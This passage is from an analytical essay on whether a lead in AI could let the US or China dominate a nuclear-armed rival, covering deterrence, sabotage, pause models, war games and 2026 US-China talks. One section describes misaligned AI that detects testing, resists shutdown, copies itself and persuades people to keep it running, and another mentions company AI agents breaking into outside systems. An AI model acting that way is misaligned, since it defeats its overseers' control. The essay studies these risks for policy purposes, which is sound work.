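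Ord is skeptical too. In a July interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, though he considered one a credible possibility.

### Chips, experiments and electricity

AI can speed up research tenfold only if it takes over nearly all of the work. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work instantly but the other 10 percent takes as long as before. Research then goes ten times as fast, and making the AI better at the first 90 percent won't speed it up further. If half of the time goes to something AI can't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish, AI can at most double the pace. A six-month lead would then be worth 12 months of progress at the old rate, instead of the 60 months it would be worth with a tenfold speed-up.

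OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and says compute may matter more as other obstacles disappear. Its researchers were each running a record number of experiments in August 2026, but the company also had far more compute than the year before, so the increase can't be due to AI agents alone.

Arbel and Tokson agree that hardware and electricity will probably be the limits, and say America's competitors may have the advantage there. China does have an advantage in electricity, but the United States is far ahead in chips, and a shortage of compute would hurt China more. Even if China automated its research, it might have too few chips to get more than the fivefold speed-up in the table, and it would then fall further behind every month. In that case, much of the lasting US lead would come from its chips.

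A lead in chips might not last forever either. If AI could help design chips, run factories and build more of both, manufacturing would become part of the feedback loop, and China has more industrial robots than the US. This loop would be much slower than the one in software. Skeptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that ideas still have to go through procurement and production. The delay would give the other country time to respond.

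### What could happen in six months?

At the current pace of progress, a six-month lead probably wouldn't put the first country to reach AGI in the "categorically different situation" that Froman asked about. That country could fix its software or win some customers before the second country caught up.

If automated research made progress ten times as fast, the first country would end those six months with AI five years ahead of its rival's. That lead would last only if the country used it to keep the rival from catching up. It might disable the rival's data centers, cut off its supply of chips, or frighten its government into giving up, though it is unclear whether any of this would work against a country with nuclear weapons. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of badly behaved AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars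 of damage. He was describing an accident, but a government with better control of its AI might do something similar to a rival on purpose.

The leader might not realize that the six months had started. Ord shows that nobody can tell from a limited stretch of measurements whether AI is heading for runaway growth, even if the monthly rate of improvement rises from 10 percent to 20 and then 30. An American president could therefore have to decide whether to attack China's AI industry without knowing whether the lead was about to become enormous or shrink to nothing. The president would also have to rely on weeks-old AI that people had barely had time to test.

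## Could an AI lead give one country control over a nuclear-armed rival?

Even if automated research put one country's AI years ahead of its rival's, that country would still have to turn its lead into power over a nuclear-armed government to end the competition permanently. It probably couldn't do that with any technology people can now describe, though it might become much richer than its rival and win a limited conventional war.

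A country with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage could dominate the whole world, though it might choose not to. A country doesn't have this advantage if any other government can still refuse its demands.

A government with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, can refuse a rival's demands by threatening retaliation. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider this threat central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence is "a key check" on what even technologically powerful states can impose on others. He thinks that while deterrence holds, AI won't necessarily let one state dominate another.

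In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skillful side usually won. He says a crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, and American superiority hasn't made it stop building them.

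Bostrom thinks superintelligence could overcome all this. In his book *Superintelligence*, he imagines a system so good at hacking, persuasion, strategy and inventing technology that nobody could resist it. In a September 2026 essay that Bauschard quotes, Dario Amodei warns that if China led in AI, it could "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)".

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

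To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to destroy nearly all of its weapons at about the same time. Missile silos are fixed, but submarines, bombers and truck-mounted missiles move around and hide. AI could help find them by combining data from satellites, drones and underwater microphones. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that AI-assisted research could make such an attack practical, and that a country able to disarm all the others without suffering unacceptable damage would have a decisive strategic advantage.

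This possibility is worth taking seriously because AI could speed up research. Navies design submarines to stay hidden for decades. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster, a century's worth of progress would arrive in ten years, well within the working life of submarines now under construction.

Fearon replies that better analysis isn't enough. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would also have to work as intended, in an operation that nobody can rehearse for real. Small chances of failure add up quickly. Here is what happens if a country has 200 weapons and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one:

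| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 200 | Average number left |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | Under 0.01 percent | 10 |
| 99 percent | 13 percent | 2 |
| 99.9 percent | 82 percent | 0.2 |

In a real attack, failures would be linked. One software fault could cause the attacker to miss every submarine, and it might not discover the fault until the rival's surviving missiles were on their way. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the podcast interview, adds that a leader would have to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons, trusting an untested capability to work perfectly.

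The defender can also make the search harder. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who thinks that combining so many sensor readings may be too hard for any computer, and that decoys can make the problem as difficult as the defender likes. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies can't follow. They could also hide weapons on the seabed.

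Nobody has built a system that tracks every submarine and launcher at once, so any estimate of how long it would take is a guess. Even with excellent designs, the attacker would have to manufacture the sensors, spread them across whole oceans and train people to act on the data. That would presumably take years, and the rival would probably notice and could respond with decoys, which are cheaper and quicker to make.

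### Shooting down the missiles

A country could also try to intercept the weapons in flight instead of destroying them on the ground. AI could help by tracking thousands of objects at once and deciding which interceptor to fire at which missile. No country has a missile shield in space, more than 40 years after Reagan proposed one.

Fearon thinks a perfect defense is even less likely than a perfect first strike. An attacker can use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, or warheads that travel part of the way around the Earth in orbit, and surround either with decoys. It can also make some choices at random. If a general picks the direction of an attack by flipping a coin in private, even a superintelligent system can't predict that direction before the order goes out.

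Nuclear bombs could also be smuggled into a country or delivered underwater. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across borders, and Ukraine secretly moved drones deep into Russia before using them against Russian airfields. Worries about American missile defense seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances underwater. Even a country with a perfect missile shield would have to search every ship and truck. Fearon seems skeptical that AI could detect all such attempts.

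Fearon treats a first strike and a missile defense as separate problems, but a country could combine them. Suppose it has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of its rival's 200 weapons, then intercepts 90 percent of those launched in return. The chance that no weapon gets through rises from 13 percent to 82 percent, the same as if the strike alone had a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each weapon. This makes domination more plausible than he allows. But the attacker would still have almost a one in five chance of losing at least one city, and the rival would have years to respond while the country built its interceptors, radars and satellites.

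### Hacking nuclear command

A cyberattack could keep launch orders from reaching submarines and missile crews, or damage the weapons' own electronics. Such an attack needs no new factories, and AI is already good at finding flaws in software. A lead of a few months could therefore matter more for hacking than for any other way of disarming a rival.

Countries can protect themselves by keeping nuclear systems off any network and by authenticating orders with random codes printed on paper. Arbel and Tokson say many of China's nuclear systems are not networked. Some messages still have to travel by radio, especially to submarines, but Fearon expects that clever encryption can protect them.

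He also points out that the effect probably wouldn't last. Engineers can repair communications, so the attacker would have to bomb the country or overthrow its government quickly. The attacker couldn't be sure its access would still work when it was needed, since the defender might have found the intrusion and left it in place as a trap.

Defending against this kind of attack has its own dangers, because a government that fears losing contact with its forces might let a machine decide when to launch. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating such decisions, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

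### Drone swarms

In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei imagined a "swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones". Powerful AI would control the drones locally, and an even more powerful AI would coordinate them around the world. The largest demonstrations so far are much smaller. DroneXL (2026) describes Chinese military footage of one soldier directing 200 drones that took off simultaneously from several vehicles. A swarm of a million would be 5,000 times as large.

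Bauschard objects that a country doesn't get drones just by having a better model. It needs minerals, components, electricity, factories, trained units and a way to get everything to the battlefield. China's strength in manufacturing makes Amodei's scenario more believable for China than for a country that led only in software. If factories are the main constraint, staying ahead in frontier models may not protect the United States from that scenario.

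A drone swarm could win battles. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold off Russia. Fearon accepts that the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent didn't consider vital, and he mentions the possibility of China trying to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will generally favor defenders, because better surveillance will expose attackers as they cross open ground. Whichever side AI favors, a nuclear power facing occupation could still use its nuclear weapons.

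Most democracies don't have nuclear weapons. Amodei could therefore be right about many of them, which would have to rely on American protection, but wrong about the United States. Drones might also get around nuclear deterrence by doing damage in small steps. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that armed forces could use them to cause havoc without obviously crossing a line that would justify a nuclear response.

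### Outgrowing the rival

The leader might not need to attack anyone. If AI could do most work, the leader's economy could grow much faster than any large economy ever has, and a rival without such AI might become too small to matter.

Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 5 percent. After ten years the first is about eight times as large as the second, and after 32 years it is about a thousand times as large. According to the interview summary, North Korea still resists American pressure even though the American economy is roughly a thousand times as large as its own, and the United States lost to much weaker opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

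The smaller country's countermeasure is to keep a working nuclear arsenal. Fearon concludes that even enormous growth would give a country little ability to take over, or even coerce, a state like North Korea. The comparison is limited, though, because the United States can outspend North Korea but doesn't have weapons a century more advanced. If growth also brought a hundred years of new technology, a country left behind might not know what it needed to defend against.

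### How large a lead would be enough?

A slight lead in AI almost certainly wouldn't give a country control over a nuclear-armed rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbering the levels of AI capability. They think a country would more plausibly need to reach, say, level 30 while its rival was still at level 15. People who favor racing seem to assume instead that AI at some level would dominate AI at every lower level, including the one just below.

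Getting that far ahead would be difficult because the rival can steal the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach 2 or 3 on a security scale of 1 to 5, where 5 means keeping out the best-resourced state hackers. Better AI might eventually close those security gaps, but they don't expect that to happen quickly.

Fearon's replies also depend on the rival having time to respond. He expects new weapons to take time to build and learn to use, but AI could shorten some of those delays. If the leader could build missile defenses faster than its rival could build new missiles, the countermeasures Fearon describes would be much less reassuring.

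He has no answer to the possibility that AI could quickly brainwash or blackmail the people who run another country's nuclear forces. But he thinks it's hard to discuss policy sensibly if we may credit AI with any ability the laws of physics allow, because we could then imagine endless threats and no defense against any of them. In that case, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere. Racing to get such powers first would make little sense, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

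Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. Before modern medicine, for example, people would have found viruses hard to imagine. They suggest that speculating about whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Their argument is a fair warning against certainty, but it doesn't show that domination is likely or give a president a usable plan for achieving it.

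### Could the leader win without conquest?

Arbel and Tokson argue that a permanent victory would require conquering the rival, ending its AI research or credibly threatening to annihilate it. Ending the research would take widespread destruction followed by continual monitoring, since the survivors could otherwise start again. They think officials who want any of this should say so openly, because most people don't understand winning a race to mean a war of domination.

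A rival with a working second strike could block all three. It could answer an invasion or a bombing campaign with nuclear weapons, and a threat of annihilation with the same threat. So if Fearon is right, permanent victory looks almost impossible, judging by Arbel and Tokson's list.

But the list leaves out rivals that stop competing by choice. Britain was the leading world power in 1900, and by the 1950s it had largely accepted American leadership, though the United States never conquered or threatened to annihilate it. A country with a large lead in AI might attract its rival's allies and best scientists. It might also supply the rival's companies with AI they couldn't easily do without. After 20 years of this, the rival's government might decide that second place was comfortable enough.

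Gradual dominance of this kind is more plausible than conquest and might greatly benefit the leading country. But it would make a poor end point for the race, because nobody could name the day it happened and the weaker country could change its mind. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952, after the United States had stopped sharing nuclear secrets with it. Arbel and Tokson overlook the peaceful cases, but they seem right that the leading country can't force a determined rival to give up for good without something close to conquest.

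### A rival that expects to lose

Truman decided not to attack while the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons. With AI, an attack might also come from the country that was behind. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the lead became durable. A very large lead that Americans thought made them safer could make China think it had little time left to act.

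*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses a theory Fearon published in 1995 to explain why this could happen even between rational governments. War is wasteful, so both sides should prefer a bargain that reflects their relative strength. They may fail to reach one because each has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. They may also fail because of a commitment problem. A country about to become overwhelmingly strong can promise to leave its rival alone, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it has superintelligence. The rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still can.

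A country that can't be disarmed has less to fear from losing, so Fearon's arguments about nuclear deterrence should reduce this danger, but only if leaders believe them. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same volume that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly believed its submarines were about to become detectable might attack just as readily as one that was right. It might instead adopt a riskier nuclear posture that left less time to check a false alarm. Rodriguez, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, also lists this among the dangers.

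Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless computing, and they think officials will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. But they add that a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over missiles in Cuba in 1962, if it could see that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. Taiwan increases the risk because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and was already a possible cause of war.

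### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, proposed using this danger to slow everyone down. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a country made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three steps:

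- covert sabotage
- open cyberattacks
- physical attacks, for instance on data centers, as a last resort

Each government would expect its rivals to do this, so none would try to build superintelligence. No government would win the race or have to fear that a rival was about to win it.

The arrangement depends on governments being able to see what their rivals are doing. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that AI projects would need security good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage them. Frontier training now takes many thousands of chips, which makes it fairly visible, but that could change. (Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI and considers extinction the default result of building superintelligence soon.)

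Better security could make mutual sabotage more dangerous. If companies used AI to fix their software and guard their buildings, sabotage and hacking might stop working, leaving missiles as the only way to stop a rival's project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly concludes its rival is hiding a project in a particular data center and fires on it. Mueller discusses protecting data centers as one way to avert attacks on AI projects, so measures that would make an ordinary race safer could undermine mutual sabotage.

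Governments would also have to agree that superintelligence was worth fighting over. A leader who saw AI as ordinary office software wouldn't expect an attack and might cross the limit by mistake. The limit would also keep moving, because better chips and algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs. Eventually a country might not need a large data center. For this reason, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently.

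A delay might still be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium under mutual sabotage and high under an American government project to win the race. They rate the risk of war as high in both. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't tell which of the two is more likely to lead to nuclear escalation. They also worry that countries would train their AI to police and outmaneuver rivals, and that this training might encourage the AI to seek power.

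It is also unclear whether anyone would carry out the threat. If nuclear weapons would protect the trailing country from conquest, they would protect the leader's data centers from missiles for much the same reason. The trailing country would have to risk its own cities to stop an AI lead it might survive.

### A race that nobody wins

A government can't use AI to dominate a rival unless it controls the AI, and the most capable systems may be the hardest to control. Rendall and colleagues describe how a government could lose that control. Developers train AI partly by rewarding behavior they like, but several different goals could produce the same behavior in training, and developers can't easily tell which goal a system has. Systems can also often detect when someone is testing them. A superintelligent system with the wrong goal would have reason to prevent people from switching it off,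 because it couldn't achieve the goal afterwards. It might copy itself to other computers or persuade people to leave it running. Even without any hostility toward people, it could do enormous harm by taking resources they need.

Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is certain. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40 percent put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or higher, though such AI would not necessarily be superintelligent.

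Racing makes the problem worse because a developer that skips safety work can move faster. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who fear that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind. Developers will also judge the danger differently, and if several could build superintelligence, the one that worried least would probably go first.

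Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety. That could work only if the government knew how large its lead was and wanted to use it this way. An intelligence explosion would leave less time for safety work just when the leading country needed it most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think that an intelligence explosion, even if likely, might not give any country a decisive strategic advantage, because the rapid progress that produced the lead would also make the AI harder to control.

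Bauschard accuses Amodei of assuming, when he writes about China, that AI will remain an obedient tool of the state. That isn't quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says Chinese projects would risk losing control, and that they could dominate democracies "even if they avoid those risks". But the objection does apply to anyone who expects AI to defeat a nuclear deterrent by manipulating people, since a system that could turn a Chinese general against his government could probably do the same to an American general.

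Even if a country keeps control of its AI, its citizens could lose control of their government. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. Most Americans might not feel they had won in that case, even though the United States would have beaten China.

If the AI escaped control, the competition between the two countries might well end for good. Rendall and colleagues say that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the present system of independent powers with a hierarchy. A superintelligence that nobody controlled could end up at the top of that hierarchy instead, above both governments.

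## Could the race end by agreement instead of victory?

The United States and China could agree to slow the race or make it safer, and they have started talking about its risks, but nothing they have agreed so far would end it. Whether they could agree to stop depends partly on how much they think the winner would gain. A government has much more reason to hurry if it expects the first superintelligence to bring a permanent lead than if it expects a temporary one.

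### Why a bigger prize makes a race more dangerous

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the first formal model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each team decides how careful to be, and being careful slows it down. The less careful the winning team is, the more likely a disaster that hurts everyone.

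Teams in the model take more risks when they are more hostile to one another, because each has more to lose if another team wins. They also take more risks when they know how far along the others are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls this an information hazard. Two teams that know they are level also know that skipping a few safety tests could decide the race. If neither knows how far along the other is, skipping those tests is less likely to make the difference. This complicates arms control, which usually works better when each side can see what the other is doing.

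In the 2016 model, a disaster could never be worse than the worst kind of defeat. Roussel and colleagues dropped that assumption, and found that states could then have selfish reasons to pause. (Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it.)

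### When would a state choose to pause?

Roussel and colleagues imagine two states that each decide whether to race to superintelligence or to pause and make it safe. Four things affect the decision:

- the capability gap, or how far one state is ahead
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing)
- the cost of losing control of AI, C, measured against the value of a safe victory, which counts as 1
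- uncertainty, which in their formulas affects how often the weaker state wins anyway

A state that races goes faster than one that pauses, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of what it has built, and both states then suffer the harm C. Pausing carries no such risk. The 15 percent is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale.

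Here is a simplified case. The two states are equally capable, and a state that races alone is certain to get there first. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 1, or losing safely, worth 1 − W, so each expects 1 − W/2. A lone racer expects 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing alone is better than pausing together only if

C < (W/2 − 0.15) / 0.15

| Winner's advantage (W) | Racing alone pays only if C is below |
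|---|---|
| 1 | about 2.3 |
| 0.7 | about 1.3 |
| 0.3 or less | (never pays) |

If only one side races, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 100 percent. That gain is worth W/2, where W is how much more winning is worth than losing. When W is 0.3, the gain is 0.15, and a 15 percent risk of forfeiting the victory would lose the racer at least as much.

When W is 1, a C of 2.3 means that losing control of AI is 2.3 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. American leaders who thought Chinese domination would be almost as bad as extinction would put C close to zero, and they would race. Leaders who would much rather lose than die would pause, as long as China did too. The result also depends heavily on the 15 percent risk. If it were only 5 percent and W were 1, racing alone would be worthwhile for any C below 9.

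A state that pauses might also find that the other one is racing. Here are one state's expected payoffs in the simplified case when W is 1:

| | C = 1 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races alone | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.175 |
| It pauses alone | −0.15 | −0.6 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 4, each state would rather pause if the other pauses, but would still race if the other races. Pausing alone doesn't make the world any safer here, because the other state is then certain to win and still takes the same 15 percent risk.

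With a C of 4, a state should therefore pause only if it thinks the chance that the other will pause is above 63 percent when W is 1, or above 43 percent when W is 0.7. A government that believes less in a winner-takes-all prize can pause with less trust in its rival.

### The four situations in the full model

In the full model, a lone racer isn't certain to win. When two equal states face the lower of the two levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues consider, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. Pausing against a racer now does a little good, since it cuts the risk of disaster from 15 to about 12 percent. Their formulas give these results for equal states:

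| | Both race | They pause if they trust each other | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, lower uncertainty | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, lower uncertainty | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| W = 1, higher uncertainty | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |

Roussel and colleagues call these three situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. More uncertainty makes a pause easier, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins.

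The fourth situation, Subversion, arises only when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both paused, W is 1, and uncertainty is low. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. But the trailing state races, because that raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Below that range both states race, and above it both pause.

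A large American lead would therefore make a pause easier at some values of C and harder at others. At a C of 4, both states would pause even without trusting each other, which equal states wouldn't do until C reached 8.9. But at a C of 2 or 3, equal states could pause if they trusted each other, while a state far behind would race no matter what the leader promised.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful. They cite opinion polls, open letters, a declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety from the same year. That evidence now looks weaker for the United States, because Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and called AI risks a hoax in September 2026.

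### Could either country check on the other?

The most important thing missing from the model is verification, a way for each side to check whether the other is keeping its promises. Roussel and colleagues concede in a footnote that without verification, a pause might be impractical even if it is in both states' interests. A government willing to pause alongside China still has to know that China has paused. It might be able to see a large data center by satellite, but it couldn't see which model the chips inside are training.

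Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want both verification and enforcement, to make cheating less attractive. In the simplified case with a C of 1, a side that races alone gets 0.7, compared with 0.5 if it pauses. A penalty above 0.2, a fifth of the value of winning, would remove the incentive to cheat. If inspectors caught only half of all cheats, the penalty would have to be twice as large.

But a state that cheated its way to a decisive strategic advantage wouldn't need to worry about sanctions, because no one could impose them any longer. So inspectors would have to catch it well before then. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to quite small violations. They find few concrete proposals for such enforcement and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

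The model also assumes that both states consider losing control equally bad, that each acts as a single person, and that they choose only once. In practice, an American president might sign an agreement that a successor abandons. A government could also choose something between racing and pausing, such as continuing with more safety work.

Roussel and colleagues also assume that one of the two states always gets superintelligence, and that the race stops when it does. A mutual pause is therefore worth only 1 − W/2, because one state still wins and the other still loses after the pause. So even the best outcome in their model is a safer race. A permanent ban would need a different model, in which neither state wins.

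### Does talk of a race create one?

Arbel and Tokson's warning that race talk could help bring a race about fits the trust situation. Suppose W is 1, C is 4, and Chinese officials are 70 percent sure that Washington would join them in pausing. They need to be 63 percent sure, so they pause. Then a year of American speeches about unchallenged dominance lowers their confidence to 50 percent, and they race, even though the technology hasn't changed. American officials see China racing and conclude that they were right.

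The speeches could also persuade Chinese officials that the prize is bigger than they had thought. If they had put W at 0.7, 50 percent confidence would have been enough for them to pause, but it would no longer be enough if they came to believe that W is 1.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument without the numbers. A country that races may convince its rival that racing is the only way to avoid being dominated, or that mutual restraint is hopeless. In 2025 they doubted that the race had begun, partly because researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were free to download. That evidence is less convincing at the end of 2026, when Washington is restricting Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers and Chinese labs seem to be keeping more of their best models to themselves.

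The usual objection is that a country that holds back alone gives away its lead. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Roussel and colleagues quote, wrote that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed to Alibaba's announced plans for superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't fully escape this objection. In their prisoner's dilemma, they lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because it may not bring a decisive strategic advantage. Mutual restraint is still worth 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true in the strict sense, since a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back. But if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. With these payoffs, racing is never worse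 and sometimes better, so a nervous government would race.

Their conclusion becomes much stronger if racing alone is also dangerous, as their arguments about safety suggest. If the value of racing alone fell from 3 to 2.5, a country whose rival held back would do strictly better by holding back too. To choose restraint, a government would then need only enough confidence that its rival would do the same.

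They don't say what to do about a rival that is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to. The objection about giving away the lead is right about a unilateral pause, but it doesn't apply to an offer to pause if China does, with inspections to verify it. A president could make that offer without slowing any American company, and China's answer would give some evidence of whether it is willing to pause.

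### What happened in simulated races

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI companies from both countries. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024.

Each turn represents about two years. A team chooses up to two policies and which AI research to fund, and it can keep these choices secret. The teams are trying to build what the designers call radically transformative AI, which is roughly AGI. If a team deploys it, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

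Teams agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly in only a few games, and even then they often defected. In some games, the facilitator privately asked everyone who had signed an agreement whether they planned to keep it, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity did not. Negotiations that began near the end of a game usually failed to produce terms that both governments could accept.

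No team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. In quite a few games, the side that was behind launched a cyberattack or military attack to stop the leader. More than one team often finished on the last turn, so those games had no single winner.

The games that went well usually involved cooperation between the governments. Teams had the best chances when they saw the problem early, built trust over several years and then made agreements with strict verification. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that the two governments often need to guarantee each other's survival and independence. Otherwise the losing side has a reason to attack before the other finishes.

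These results support the idea that fear and mistrust can wreck an agreement that would benefit both sides. Most of the games included people who knew a good deal about AI risk, and they raced anyway. But a game may make racing look more natural than it is. The designers gave each team victory conditions, and players faced almost no real consequences if their AI destroyed the world, so their own C, in the terms of Roussel and colleagues, was close to zero.

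The evidence has other weaknesses, most of which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. The three people who ran the games also helped design the exercise and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied largely on memory for the rest. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk, and none of the in-person games took place in China. Players from Europe and the United States often portrayed Chinese leaders as careful about safety, but this only shows how those players imagine Beijing would behave.

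The games also can't show whether superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, because the designers set the technology's power in advance. They are more useful as evidence about negotiation. A treaty that relies on good intentions probably won't last for years if people who worry about AI can't keep a promise through an afternoon game.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI. They also agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they would also speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries.

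The US and China don't seem to have fully agreed on what to call the subject of their talks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence". The Chinese government called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to next compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) shows that the arrangement includes no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, public statements still didn't cover who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according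 to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, as OpenAI's broke into outside systems that summer, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government. A quick warning that it was an accident, with details that Chinese engineers could check, might stop the two countries from escalating. But the government sending the warning would have to admit that one of its companies had lost control of its agents, and might reveal what the company's models could do.

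Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the main result on AI was an agreement that people should always be involved in military decisions that use it. He said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

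The Chinese account is vaguer. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reproduces a report by the state news agency, Xinhua. According to the report, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence". The report doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions. Xinhua may have left it out, but an agreement that only one side has described in detail is a weak basis for a stricter one.

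Even in Bessent's version, both countries could keep building autonomous weapons as fast as they liked. One officer could approve an attack and let a swarm of drones choose the targets. Neither country could easily check afterwards whether a person in the other's command center had made a decision or just approved the software's recommendation.

Bessent also said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. The Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions the same week. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global AI rules. He and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

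### Slowing down without a treaty

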